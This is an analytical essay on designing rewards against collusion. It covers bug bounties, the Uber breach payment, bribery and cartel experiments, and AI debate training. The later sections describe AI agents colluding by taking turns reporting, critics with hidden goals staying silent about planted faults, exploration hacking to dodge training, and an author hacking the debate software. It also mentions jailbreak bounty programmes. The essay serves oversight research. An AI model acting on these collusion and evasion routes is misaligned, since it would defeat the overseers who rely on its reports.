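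In the AI version, the first agent to stop colluding and hand over its records would avoid any penalty, and later reports would earn less. Other agents could work as dedicated informers. If one noticed that several bidders in a series of auctions seemed to be taking turns to win, it could flag the pattern, and an overseer would pay it from a bounty pool after verifying the report. Informers could also watch the market without taking part, or disturb it to see whether the suspicious coordination survives.

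Idowu and colleagues recognise that agents could take turns colluding and reporting. Suppose two agents each make 30 from fixing prices. One reports the scheme, keeps its 30 and receives a bounty of 20, while the other gives up its 30 and pays a penalty of 40. Together they come out 10 ahead, and they can swap roles next time. The scheme becomes unprofitable only if the second agent's penalty exceeds 50, which is the first agent's gain plus its bounty. Taking away the first agent's gain too would lower that threshold to 20, but make confessing less attractive.

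One design tries to avoid paying rewards at all. An agent that breaks away from a price-fixing arrangement by cutting its price is guaranteed extra revenue, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. In theory, the guarantee makes every agent want to break away first, so prices fall to the competitive level and nobody has to pay out.

The legal rules for planners are harder to apply to AI agents. The SEC can investigate who directed a fraud, but agents may learn to collude without any of them planning it or representing it internally as collusion. A human informant can supply documents and testify, whereas an agent's report may consist of summaries or probabilities that an overseer can't easily check. An agent's identity is also much less stable than a person's. The SEC can permanently bar a person who makes three frivolous award claims, but a developer could evade a similar ban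 on an agent by changing 1% of its weights and deploying it under a new name. There is no accepted standard for how much a model must change to count as a different one.

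## Can bug bounties and red-team payouts be used to plant faults or buy silence?

The firm pays the bug bounty, and the engineer who wrote the flaw usually loses nothing, so an engineer can plant a flaw for a friend to report and both can profit. Similarly, the English government, not the robber, funded the £40 reward it once paid for convicting a highway robber.

Suppose the bounty is $10,000. The friend collects it and hands over half, leaving each of them $5,000 richer before tax. Their main worry is that the firm will trace the flaw. Say it does so with probability d, refuses to pay, and costs the engineer J in lost earnings and legal trouble. The pair's average profit is then

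(1 − d) × 10,000 − dJ.

If d is 5%, J has to exceed $190,000 to make the scheme unprofitable. A well-paid engineer who expects to stay for years could easily lose that much. A contractor whose job ends next month or a volunteer on an open-source project might not.

Making the engineer pay the $10,000 would remove the profit. But most flaws are honest mistakes, and an engineer who also feared for their reputation would be willing to pay a finder more than $10,000 to keep quiet.

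An engineer can also exploit a bounty program without planting a fault, by leaving a real flaw noticed at work in place and telling a friend, who reports it for the bounty. The firm then pays for information its own engineer already had, and users stay exposed in the meantime.

### Who may claim a bounty

Microsoft's bounty terms, updated on 20 November 2026, exclude employees, their parents, siblings, spouses and children, and anyone who lives with them. They also exclude people who worked for the company in the previous six months, including contractors with access to its internal network. Friends and cousins can still claim. Claimants must promise that the report is their own work and uses no information belonging to someone else, so a friend acting on a tip would break the terms, but Microsoft would have to find out about the tip to enforce this.

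Claimants also have to file a US tax form and, unless they are minors, can't name someone else to receive the money. These rules make it harder to collect under a false name. Microsoft learns who received the bounty, but not whom that person shares it with.

Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, which covers the Firefox browser, addresses planting more directly by barring claims from anyone who wrote the buggy code or helped contribute it. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program FAQ* extends this to anyone who reviewed the code. Firefox is open-source and accepts code from volunteers, so a rule that excluded only employees would miss many people who could plant a flaw.

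When several people report the same flaw, Microsoft pays the first eligible one, although it may pay a later reporter for new information. This favors someone who planted the flaw, because they know about it before anyone else, much as a dishonest proposer can prepare its own challenge before publishing a fraud. Mozilla splits the bounty among outsiders who report within 48 hours of each other. Speed then matters less, but a friend who heard about an honest report in time could file one too and take $5,000 of a $10,000 bounty.

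Another of Mozilla's rules is probably a better obstacle to planting. For flaws in Firefox and its other applications, Mozilla reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find the same bug, because it wants to pay for flaws it would otherwise have missed. Anyone planting a flaw has to write one that those tools will fail to detect for a week, and the tools keep improving.

### The HackerOne employee

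HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies and stores the reports researchers submit. In 2022, one of its employees copied some of these reports and sent them anonymously to the affected companies, hoping to collect a second bounty for each flaw. The employee had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June, according to The Stack.

On 22 June, a customer complained about a submission that closely resembled an earlier one and came with intimidating messages. HackerOne identified the employee and cut off their access in under 24 hours, then fired them. It notified seven customers and said it would decide with its lawyers whether to refer the case for prosecution, according to the company statement quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor*. Dark Reading's *HackerOne Employee Fired for Stealing and Selling Bug Reports for Personal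 Gain* reports that the employee had collected a handful of bounties through a fictitious account, and that the original finders kept their own bounties.

The flaws were real and honest researchers had already reported them, so this was theft from the customers who paid twice. But it shows that an insider can collect bounties by posing as an outside researcher. The employee's threats helped the customer spot the scheme, which might otherwise have lasted longer. HackerOne says that duplicate reports are common because researchers often find the same flaw independently.

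### Uber's $100,000

Uber used its bounty programme to keep a data breach quiet, as detailed in the appeal court's opinion, reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber over a 2014 breach. In October 2016, hackers found login keys in Uber's private code and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people.

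Joseph Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, and some of his colleagues tracked the hackers down. Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which described the break-in as research under the bounty programme and did not mention that they had downloaded data. The hackers first signed with pseudonyms, and Uber later got them to sign again with their real names. At the appeal hearing, a prosecutor said that Sullivan had raised the programme's maximum payment from $10,000 to $100,000 to allow the payment. According to Courthouse News, Sullivan's lawyer replied that "there is no bug bounty purity test" and that Uber could change its programme as it liked.

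Nobody at Uber told the FTC, and Sullivan approved further statements to the agency that Uber encrypted its stored data, although the breach had exposed unencrypted data. The breach stayed secret for about a year, until Dara Khosrowshahi, who took over as chief executive in 2017, discovered what had happened, fired Sullivan and made it public. The FTC then withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and imposed extra reporting duties.

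One of the hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision (concealing a felony). In May 2023, a judge sentenced him to three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. The appeals court upheld his conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November, writing that the hackers' illegal conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA". The U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case in its *Order List* (2026) of 29 June, so the conviction stands.

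In this case Uber was the overseen party and the FTC was the overseer. The hackers had evidence the FTC would have wanted, but going to the authorities would have risked prosecution, so Uber's offer had to compete with whatever else they could do with the data rather than with a reward for reporting. That made the payment partly a ransom. The judges also worried that if a company could authorise a hack afterwards, thieves could steal data and then demand a bounty agreement as well as money.

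### Has anyone planted a flaw for a bounty?

Neither case involved a planted flaw, and we can't infer from them how often planting happens. Mozilla's rule against paying the author of buggy code isn't evidence of planting either, since a careful lawyer could have written it without any incident in mind. It is uncertain whether anyone has provably planted a flaw to collect a bounty.

Planting would be hard to prove. The HackerOne employee had to open other people's reports, which left records of access. An engineer who plants a flaw only has to write code, as part of the job, and a deliberate flaw can look just like a careless one. Investigators would probably need messages between the engineer and the friend, or a payment from one to the other. A lack of confirmed cases would therefore be weak evidence that planting is rare.

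### What AI companies pay for

AI companies run ordinary security bounties and also pay people to defeat their models' safeguards. SecurityWeek reports that, besides its $50,000 reward for a universal jailbreak, OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for AI safety flaws through its public programme. An earlier Anthropic programme offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system, particularly those that could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

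The public programmes leave out much of what matters most for safety. OpenAI accepts reports of hijacked AI agents, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account bans, but not jailbreaks. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, though it gives an email address for reporting them and has opened a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's biological programme is private. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign an NDA. Vetting makes it harder to enter under a false identity, but it also lets the company pick its own challengers.

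The company that pays a bounty usually also decides whether a finding qualifies. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all reserve this decision. A researcher who disagrees with Microsoft can ask for one more review, and Microsoft's terms limit any damages to $100. In the short run, a firm could save a $10,000 bounty by rejecting a valid report and fixing the flaw anyway. A firm that did this often would lose its researchers, but outsiders can't easily tell when it happens because the reports are confidential.

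Clear tests reduce this discretion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer five set biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering its moderation system. A prompt either passes or fails this test, although OpenAI still decided what to pay for partial successes.

Judging how serious a jailbreak is takes more discretion. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 based on how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers could discover it. A method that a trusted reporter keeps secret can score zero for discoverability. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but if a company used the scale to set rewards, keeping the method secret could lower the reporter's pay. Anthropic can set the overall rating above the calculated score but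 not below it, which is a useful limit on a company grading its own product.

### When does confidentiality become bought silence?

Nearly every firm that offers a bounty asks the researcher to stay quiet for a while. Suppose a flaw would cost a firm $200,000 in lost business if it became public, and fixing it would cost $50,000. If the researcher can publish after 90 days, the firm will fix the flaw. If the researcher needs the firm's permission to publish, the firm can pay the $10,000 bounty, which it owes either way, and leave the flaw alone. That is cheaper than fixing it if the chance of the flaw becoming public some other way is below 25%.

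A small bounty can buy this silence because publishing pays the researcher little or nothing. A whistleblower with a claim to 30% of a large fine would want far more to stay quiet. An overworked security team with no deadline can also produce the same silence, even if the firm doesn't intend to hide anything.

Companies reasonably reply that publishing a flaw before there is a fix tells attackers how to use it. The case for waiting is even stronger for a method that gets a model to help with biological weapons. A researcher who publishes a working prompt can't take it back, and it may also work on other companies' models.

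The difference between a reasonable delay and bought silence therefore depends largely on what ends the delay. Mozilla tells researchers that it is "not trying to buy your silence". It may keep a report private for a limited time while it works on a fix, but the reporter can make it public earlier if circumstances warrant, for example if Mozilla ignores the report. Microsoft requires confidentiality until it has fixed the flaw, and for another 30 days for details that would help attackers. A researcher who sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix loses the bounty. Anthropic's security bounty terms support eventual publication, but researchers must not disclose even the existence of a flaw until the company gives written permission. Someone who reports a flaw second earns nothing and still has to wait for that permission. However, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar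 flaws to other companies.

Some jailbreaks may have no fix for a long time, as Anthropic acknowledges in its draft scale, so waiting for one could take indefinitely long. A compromise would be to let researchers disclose, after a fixed period, that they had found a serious jailbreak, when they reported it and whether it still worked, without explaining the method. This would put pressure on the company while giving attackers little help, though knowing that a method exists might encourage some to look for it.

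Evaluators who work inside a company face a similar problem. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). One of them, the safety organisation Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. It got OpenAI to agree that it could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can therefore at least tell readers if a restriction affected its findings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI had promised.

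### When AI writes the code and hunts for the bugs

AI has made bug reports very easy to produce. Google paused part of its open-source bounty seven months after warning about AI submissions that described trivial or imaginary bugs, according to Keverenge. Meanwhile, Google's own AI agents were finding real flaws that people had missed for years.

Suppose an automated report costs $1 to produce and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $10,000. It earns $10 on average, so sending thousands is profitable. If each report takes $100 of staff time to review, the firm spends an average of $100,000 on reviews for each valid flaw it finds. Microsoft and Anthropic now require people to check AI-assisted reports before submitting them, and Mozilla may pay less for valid bugs from people who send too many invalid ones.

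A deposit, like the one rollups require from challengers, would be more direct. If reporters lost $50 for each invalid report, the automated sender would lose about $41 per report, while a researcher who was right nine times out of ten would lose only $5 on average. But a firm that kept the lost deposits could reject a valid report and both avoid paying the bounty and keep the $50, so it would be better to give the deposits to a charity or destroy them.

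AI coding models may also make it easier to deny planting a flaw. Mozilla's rule depends on who wrote the buggy code, and an engineer can now say that a model wrote it. That may be true if the engineer only asked for a design likely to contain a weakness. But firms can keep records of the instructions engineers give these models, which could be better evidence of intent than firms ever had for code written by hand.

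People can also profit from faults that nobody planted. If a popular coding model tends to make the same mistake in thousands of programs, whoever learns this first can search for the mistake and claim many bounties. The model's developer is well placed to do this, and a company that sold both a coding model and a bug-hunting service could earn more from the service when the model made more mistakes. This is speculative, but a ban on claims by the code's author might not cover it.

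Firms can respond by running AI bug hunters on their own code before release. This should catch many planted flaws without the firm paying a bounty. A developer can also train one model to attack and defend itself, without any outsider. But in-house testing leaves the firm in control of the challenger, and a bug hunter built on the same model that wrote the code may miss that model's mistakes.

Independent researchers may have to look for flaws with weaker models than the one Anthropic can use itself. The filters on Claude Fable 5 are meant to block bug-bounty work, along with searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. Anthropic's reason is that attackers could use the same abilities, and it intends to keep the restriction until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

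## What have experiments with people measured?

Court cases and company announcements mostly reveal collusion that failed because somebody discovered it. Experimenters can instead offer a reward to some overseers and not to others, then compare what the two groups do. In *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2016) did this across the whole urban property tax department of Punjab, Pakistan.

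### Tax inspectors on commission

Each of the department's 482 areas has an inspector, a clerk and a constable, who supply the facts that a formula uses to set the tax on each property. The tax on a rented home is ten times the tax on one the owner lives in, and hardly anyone checks the team's records. An inspector who lists a rented house as owner-occupied saves the landlord a lot of money and can ask for some of it.

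Khan and colleagues randomly chose 218 areas where tax staff could earn bonuses over two years, and many staff could double their salaries. In the simplest scheme, a team received 20–40% of the revenue it collected above a benchmark based on past collections. A second scheme also adjusted the bonus for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments. In a third, a committee of senior officials ranked the teams.

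Revenue grew by about 41% in the bonus areas and 28% elsewhere. Bonuses for revenue alone brought in the most, about 14% more than in comparable areas without bonuses. The committee's scheme brought in only about 6% more, a difference that could be due to chance.

Bribes seem to have risen as well. Surveyors asked owners how much someone with a similar property would typically pay the tax staff unofficially in a year. The average answer was about 1,870 Pakistani rupees in ordinary areas and 594 rupees (about $6) higher in the bonus areas, an increase of 32%. But this estimate is imprecise, and chance alone would produce an increase this large a little less than one time in ten. Owners in the bonus areas also said that bribes were more frequent. The question about amounts was indirect because few people in a pilot survey would say whether they had paid a bribe themselves, which is another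 limitation.

The typical owner's tax bill didn't change. Nearly all the extra revenue came from a small number of properties that the teams revalued or added to the tax rolls. There were about 180 of these per area, compared with 97 in ordinary areas. More than half of the supposedly new properties dated from before 2011, when the experiment began, and a third were over five years old. Inspectors had probably known about many of them and kept quiet until the bonus made reporting them worthwhile.

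In the bonus areas, owners of these properties paid about 4,600 rupees more tax than typical owners, compared with 2,800 more in ordinary areas. They didn't report the increase in bribes that other owners did, although the survey is too imprecise to confirm this difference.

### How the bonus raises the price of silence

Khan and colleagues explain the results with a bargaining model. Suppose an inspector could hide 1,000 rupees of an owner's tax. Officials might seal the property, and the owner would need to save at least 100 rupees to accept that risk, so the owner will pay a bribe of up to 900. The inspector will accept anything above 100, which makes up for the risk or bad conscience. If they split the difference, the bribe is 500.

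Now the inspector's team gets a 30% bonus, which we treat as the inspector's own for simplicity. Staying silent means giving up 300, so the inspector won't accept less than 400. The owner will still pay up to 900, and the bribe rises to 650. The government collects nothing in either case, and the owner pays 150 more.

The bonus has a different effect on a pair with more to fear. If hiding the tax costs each of them 400, the owner will pay at most 600. Without a bonus, the inspector needs at least 400 and they can make a deal. With it, the inspector needs 700, so the deal collapses and the owner pays the full tax. In general, the pair will hide the tax only if

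r + x + y < 1,

where x and y are the owner's and the inspector's costs of hiding each rupee.

The earlier bribery condition, r < 1 + g/P, assumed that a secret deal cost nothing to make. Because collusion has costs, a much smaller reward can still break some deals, and it makes silence more expensive for everyone else.

Collusion fits the evidence better than effort alone. Staff in the bonus areas reported working about the same hours, with less time in the field, and many of the properties they added were old. Harder work could still account for some of the extra revenue, and a more diligent inspector might also find more owners to extort.

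The experiment provides little evidence about self-flagging, because an owner who volunteered for a full assessment in return for the team's bonus would still lose most of the tax. There was little sign that inspectors invented tax debts to earn more. Independent surveyors measured the revalued properties and found that, on average, the owners owed about what the inspectors had charged.

### Changing who pays the auditor

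A bonus lets an overseer demand a larger bribe to stay silent. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues instead tried to make overseers less dependent on the firms they checked.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain polluting plants to submit an audit every year, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors therefore probably weren't taking all the measurements. Auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but when engineers from independent colleges repeated the measurements, only 56% were within it.

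The experiment covered 473 plants and changed four things for about half of them:

- A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on their accuracy.

These changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from roughly 29% of readings to 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't seem to be the reason for the drop.

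The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants discharged cleaner water. Part of this gap comes from a few extremely high readings among the other plants, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, which makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

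Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't separate the effects of each. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect. But accuracy pay began at the same time for every plant under the new rules, so something else could have caused the jump.

The best and worst pay differed by only 17,500 rupees per audit, or about $350, and a plant facing closure could easily have offered an auditor more. Auditors may have feared losing their licences, which is close to Becker and Stigler's idea of making an overseer's job too valuable to risk. Plants may also have found it awkward to bribe an auditor they had just met. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that, over a longer period, plants or auditors might have learned to bribe the engineers who did the rechecking.

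An auditor paid for accuracy, unlike one paid a share of the penalty, earns nothing extra from a violation and so has no reason to arrange one. But paying for accuracy requires someone who can recheck the auditor's work.

### Cartels in the laboratory

Laboratory studies of price-fixing come closer to self-flagging, because the people who break the rule can also collect the reward for reporting it. For *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) recruited 390 people in Stockholm and Rome to play firms that competed in pairs.

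In each round, both players chose a price from 0 to 12. If both chose the competitive price of 3, each earned 100 points. If both chose 9, each earned 180, but if one chose 9 and the other undercut it with 7, the one who chose 7 earned 296 and the other earned 20. Before choosing, the players could form a cartel by agreeing on a price. Except in a version without enforcement, the authorities had a 10% chance each round of discovering a cartel and fining each member 200 points.

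Members could also report their own cartel, either secretly before seeing each other's prices or openly afterwards. Four groups played under different rules.

| Rule | What happens if one member reports | Chance per round that a pair without a cartel forms one | Share of cartel rounds with a report | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | Reporting isn't possible | 72% | n/a | 4.9 |
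| Fines | Both members pay 200 | 32% | 9% | 5.3 |
| Leniency | The reporter pays nothing and the partner pays 200 | 18% | 51% | 4.8 |
| Reward | The reporter receives the partner's 200 | 22% | 94% | 4.0 |

Ordinary fines reduced the number of cartels but raised the average price. Some players used reports to punish partners who undercut them, even though reporting also cost the reporter 200. The threat of being reported helped hold cartels together. In an extra test in Rome, Bigoni and colleagues removed the option to report, and the average cartel price fell from 5.0 to 3.6. Players punished cheats even when they would never meet them again, so revenge seems to have mattered as well as future profit. The bribery calculations in earlier sections leave out revenge. A challenger who is angry enough may turn down a bribe that would pay better than reporting.

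Players formed cartels to report them. Under the reward rule, members reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the first round. A player could agree to charge 9, secretly charge 7, and report the cartel, earning 496 points while the partner lost 180. The player profited by betraying the partner, much as the highway robber John Wills collected a reward for giving evidence against his accomplice.

Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten (2007) had suggested this motive in *Blowing the Whistle*, after an earlier experiment in which three firms competed for a single round. Bigoni and colleagues recount that, in that experiment, rewards funded by the other members' fines led to more cartels than ordinary fines did, although theory predicted fewer. In the later experiment, rewards also made players more willing to propose a cartel than leniency did, but the cartels collapsed almost at once and customers paid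 lower prices than under any other rule.

Bigoni and colleagues also tried denying leniency to the cartel's ringleader, a restriction similar to the whistleblower rules for people who plan a fraud. The restriction didn't change how well leniency deterred cartels, but prices rose. They consider this result preliminary because they hadn't designed the experiment to test it.

### Could the members take turns?

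The players could earn more by fixing prices every round and taking turns reporting the cartel than by betraying each other. Idowu and colleagues worry that AI agents could do the same.

When the reporter receives the partner's entire fine, each report transfers 200 points from one partner to the other, so the pair loses nothing overall. Reporting also removes the risk of discovery, because the authorities don't fine a cartel again after a member has reported it. If neither partner reports, the pair has a 10% chance of two fines of 200 points, an expected loss of 40 points per round.

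No pair took turns, although doing so would have been profitable. Each pair had an 85% chance of staying together after every round. If both members expect any betrayal to end their cooperation for the rest of the match, the member due to pay the fine can expect about 1,090 points in total from continuing. Undercutting the partner and filing a rival report, which halves the fine, would bring only about 760. The member due to collect can expect about 1,310 points from continuing, compared with 1,060 from betraying the partner.

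But the players had no easy way to arrange this. They were anonymous, and the only messages they could exchange were proposed prices. When one player reported the cartel, the other couldn't tell whether the report was an offer to take turns or a betrayal. The experiment shows that strangers who can discuss only prices don't readily discover the scheme. Managers who can talk freely, or AI agents that can send each other text, might discover it much more easily.

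Destroying part of the fine would make taking turns reporting less attractive. If the reporter receives only a share r of the fine, each report costs the pair 200(1 − r). If r is below 0.8, that is more than the 40 they expect to lose by keeping quiet, so destroying just over a fifth of the fine would make keeping quiet the better option for the pair. But a smaller reward also gives each member less reason to betray the other, and betrayal broke up the cartels in the experiment.

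### Bribery between people who will meet again

Abbink and Wu (2017), in *Reward self-reporting to deter corruption*, also ran a laboratory experiment that rewarded people for reporting their own bribery. They compared rules that let only one side report with rules that let both the client and the official report. Letting both report was highly effective at deterring bribes, since each side then has to worry that the other will take the reward.

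They worry less when they expect to deal with each other again. In an earlier version of the study, *Reward Self-Reporting to Deter Corruption*, Wu and Abbink (2013) found that rewards deterred people strongly when they didn't expect another encounter, but only weakly when they did. A lasting relationship gives both sides something to lose by reporting. It would also let them take turns collecting rewards, although an official may simply not want to lose a client who pays regular bribes.

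This supports the case for moving overseers around, as Gujarat's lottery did, but moving them isn't enough by itself. Most inspectors in Punjab changed areas every two or three years, and bribery remained common.

### Did any experiment vary the share that disappears?

None of these experiments tested a range of reward shares while holding the penalty constant. The bonus in Punjab ranged from 20% to 40%, but the government gave higher rates to areas with less past revenue. Differences between areas with different rates could therefore reflect their size or wealth as much as the bonus.

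The nearest comparison is between the leniency and reward rules in the cartel experiment. Under both rules, a lone reporter escapes the fine and the partner pays 200. Nobody in the game receives that money under leniency (r = 0), while the reporter gets all of it under the reward rule (r = 1).

Raising the share of the fine paid out from 0 to 1 increased the share of cartel rounds with a report from 51% to 94% and lowered the average price from 4.8 to 4.0. But it also raised the rate at which players tried to form cartels from 38% to 48%. We can't tell from the experiment whether paying out a share of 0.5 or 0.8 would have kept most of these benefits with a smaller increase in attempts to form cartels.

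Even this comparison doesn't test a proposer who owns a second account, because every player kept their own earnings and reporting made one member richer at the other's expense. A proposer who controls both accounts has no partner, so the distrust that broke up the laboratory cartels wouldn't arise. These experiments therefore probably overstate how well a large reward works against parties who share their money.

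A direct test could let one player control both an overseen firm and a challenger, with an independent challenger who might also find the violation. The share r would be varied at random, and players in some groups could also be allowed to offer bribes. The results could then be compared with the share of about 0.65 that was best in the earlier calculation. If real challengers turn down bribes out of anger or honesty, as some cartel members gave up money to punish a cheat, the best share would be lower.

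## Does debate stop two copies of one AI from cooperating?

The players in the price-fixing experiments kept their own earnings, so each could profit by betraying a partner. Debate is meant to give two AI agents a similar reason to betray each other, even when they are copies of one model. Irving and colleagues made the game zero-sum, so a critic that spares the author loses exactly as much as the author gains.

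Suppose an author's solution contains a fault. If the critic keeps quiet, the author gets seven of the judge's eight votes and scores 0.875, while the critic scores 0.125. If the critic points out the fault, the author gets only two votes and scores 0.25, while the critic scores 0.75. Silence raises the author's score by 0.625 and lowers the critic's by the same amount, so no bribe would leave both better off.

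In the earlier bribery calculation, the room for a deal was P + g − rP. Debate sets r to 1, and g is zero because the 0.625 points already include everything the author gets from an unnoticed fault. The room for a deal is therefore P − P, which is zero.

Two agents also gain nothing by swapping roles and sparing each other's faults, because each saves 0.625 points as author and gives up 0.625 as critic. Irving and colleagues note more generally that remembering past debates doesn't change the best way to play a zero-sum game. A cartel can gain from cooperation because its customers pay for it, but debaters can only gain points from each other.

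Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both are honest, but decided it would probably make things worse. The designers have no independent way to recognise honesty, so the agents could support each other's lies and collect the reward.

A strict zero-sum rule also gives a critic no reward for agreeing with a correct answer. The critic scores zero if it confirms the answer and all eight votes go to the author, but 0.25 if it invents a fault and wins two of the votes. The rule that discourages leniency therefore encourages false accusations, and the judge has to be good enough to reject them.

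### Separate models

The argument works best when author and critic are separate networks and each learns only from its own score. A critic that keeps quiet about the fault scores 0.125 when it could have scored 0.75, so training makes silence rarer, regardless of what happens to the author.

Irving and colleagues warn that if the author is much stronger than the critic, it could tell lies that the critic can't refute. They propose using the same weights for both, which keeps them evenly matched but raises the question of whether a network will work against itself.

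### One network with two scores

Debate can stop two copies of one AI from cooperating, provided that training credits each role only for its own results. Kenton and colleagues do this by fixing the earlier part of a debate and sampling several continuations. To train the critic, they have the model write several critiques of the same solution, and the training algorithm compares those critiques with one another.

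In the example, a critique that exposes the fault scores 0.75 and a lenient one scores 0.125, for an average of 0.4375. The exposing critique scores about 0.31 above average, so training makes the model more likely to write critiques like it. The calculation leaves out the author's loss, even though the same weights produced the solution.

*SPIRAL* (2025), which trains one network to play both sides of zero-sum games, separates the roles in another way, by comparing each role's results with that role's own average. It does this because one side may have an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. If critics average 0.8 and authors 0.2, a critic that scores 0.7 has done worse than usual, but it would look successful against the combined average of 0.5.

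Separate scoring removes the reward for leniency, but the two roles still share weights. The next section covers what happens when developers train both together. A critic might also go easy on a similar model even without a reward for doing so, which is a separate issue.

### Adding the scores together

The argument for debate fails if training credits the model with the sum of the author's and critic's scores. That sum is always 1, whether the critic exposes the fault or hides it. No debate scores above or below average, so the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

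*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this for GRPO, a common training method that scores each output relative to a group of others. In the setup it analyses, every output contains a strategy for both players of a zero-sum game, and the algorithm scores the output once in each role. An output that scores 0.6 in one role scores −0.6 in the other, so the two updates cancel exactly. The proof doesn't apply to separate copies of a model, or to training that compares each result only with others from the same role.

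A model trained this way might remain a diligent critic if it began as one, because GRPO usually includes another term that pulls the model back towards its starting behaviour. But its diligence would depend on habits from earlier training, and a small penalty for long critiques could be enough to give silence a higher reward.

### What burning does when one model plays both roles

Burning part of the penalty increases the loss from self-flagging when the parties are separate, but it has a different effect when one model plays both roles. The following derivation is our own and doesn't come from the literature on debate.

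Measure the penalty P in points. If training adds the two scores, a flag changes the total by

−P + rP = −(1 − r)P.

When r is below 1, every flag lowers the total (by 0.3 points if P = 0.6 and r = 0.5), so the model does best by never reporting its own faults. When r is 1, flagging makes no difference to the total. When r is above 1, flagging raises the total, and the model can earn points by planting faults and then reporting them. With the same P and r = 1.5, each planted fault earns it 0.3 points more than a correct solution that nobody flags. Developers can award as many points as they like, so only good judgement prevents them from setting r this high.

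If training scores each role separately, burning part of the critic's reward has almost no effect, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number can't change which behaviour earns the most. Suppose three possible critiques would earn the critic 0.75, 0.5 and 0.125 points. Halving these rewards changes them to 0.375, 0.25 and 0.0625, and the first critique still earns the most.

GRPO also divides each group's scores by how much they vary, which would cancel the halving. Without that step, the critic's updates would be half as large, so the critic might learn more slowly and the author's updates would have more influence on the shared weights.

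Burning does matter if the critic weighs its reward against a fixed cost. Suppose the critic earns rP for a correct flag and loses f for a false alarm. It should flag an answer only if it thinks the chance of a fault is above

f/(f + rP).

With P = 1 and f = 0.25, the threshold is 20% when r is 1, 33% when r is 0.5, and 71% when r is 0.1. Burning would therefore make the critic report fewer of its suspicions. Kenton and colleagues' training similarly deducts points from critiques that exceed the word limit. Halving the critic's share of the votes without changing that deduction would double the deduction's weight relative to the votes.

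Burning part of the penalty also gives separate models a reason to cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Suppose two models swap roles and each makes one fault as author. The penalty P is 0.6, and the challenger receives half of it (r = 0.5). If both flag, each loses 0.6 and earns 0.3, for a net loss of 0.3. If neither flags, neither loses anything. At r = 1, they would gain nothing by staying silent. Training that treats each debate as a separate episode wouldn't directly reward this cooperation, but there seems to be no good reason to create the incentive.

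r = 1 therefore looks like the best choice for debate. The reason to burn a deposit was to stop a proposer from recovering money through a second account. An author that learns only from its own score can't recover anything from the critic's score, so that reason doesn't apply.

### Models with goals beyond the score

So far the agents have behaved as if they cared only about their scores. A model might instead develop a goal that extends beyond the debate, such as getting a hidden fault into software that people will use. If author and critic both have that goal, an unnoticed fault benefits both, and g is no longer zero.

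If the critic values the fault's survival at h points, it does better by staying silent whenever h is greater than rP, even if the author offers it nothing. If P is 0.6 and h is 2, even a critic that receives the whole penalty stays silent.

A developer could raise the reward for pointing out faults, but unlike a bribe-taker offered more money, the critic must sometimes point them out before the reward can affect it. Silence gets low scores, so training should then gradually make the critic speak up more often. If the critic never mentions a certain kind of fault, training has no successful example to reinforce. Researchers call it *exploration hacking* when a model avoids trying a behaviour so that training can't strengthen it.

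Suppose the algorithm samples a group of eight critiques for each faulty solution. If the model mentions the fault in 1% of its critiques, about 8% of the groups contain an example to learn from. If it mentions the fault in only one critique in a million, about one group in 125,000 contains an example.

Irving and colleagues describe another way for the agents to escape the zero-sum game. A capable author could hack the software that runs the debate so that both agents win forever. The critic could expose the attempt and win the debate, but it might prefer to let the hack succeed.

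### Could diversity prevent collusion?

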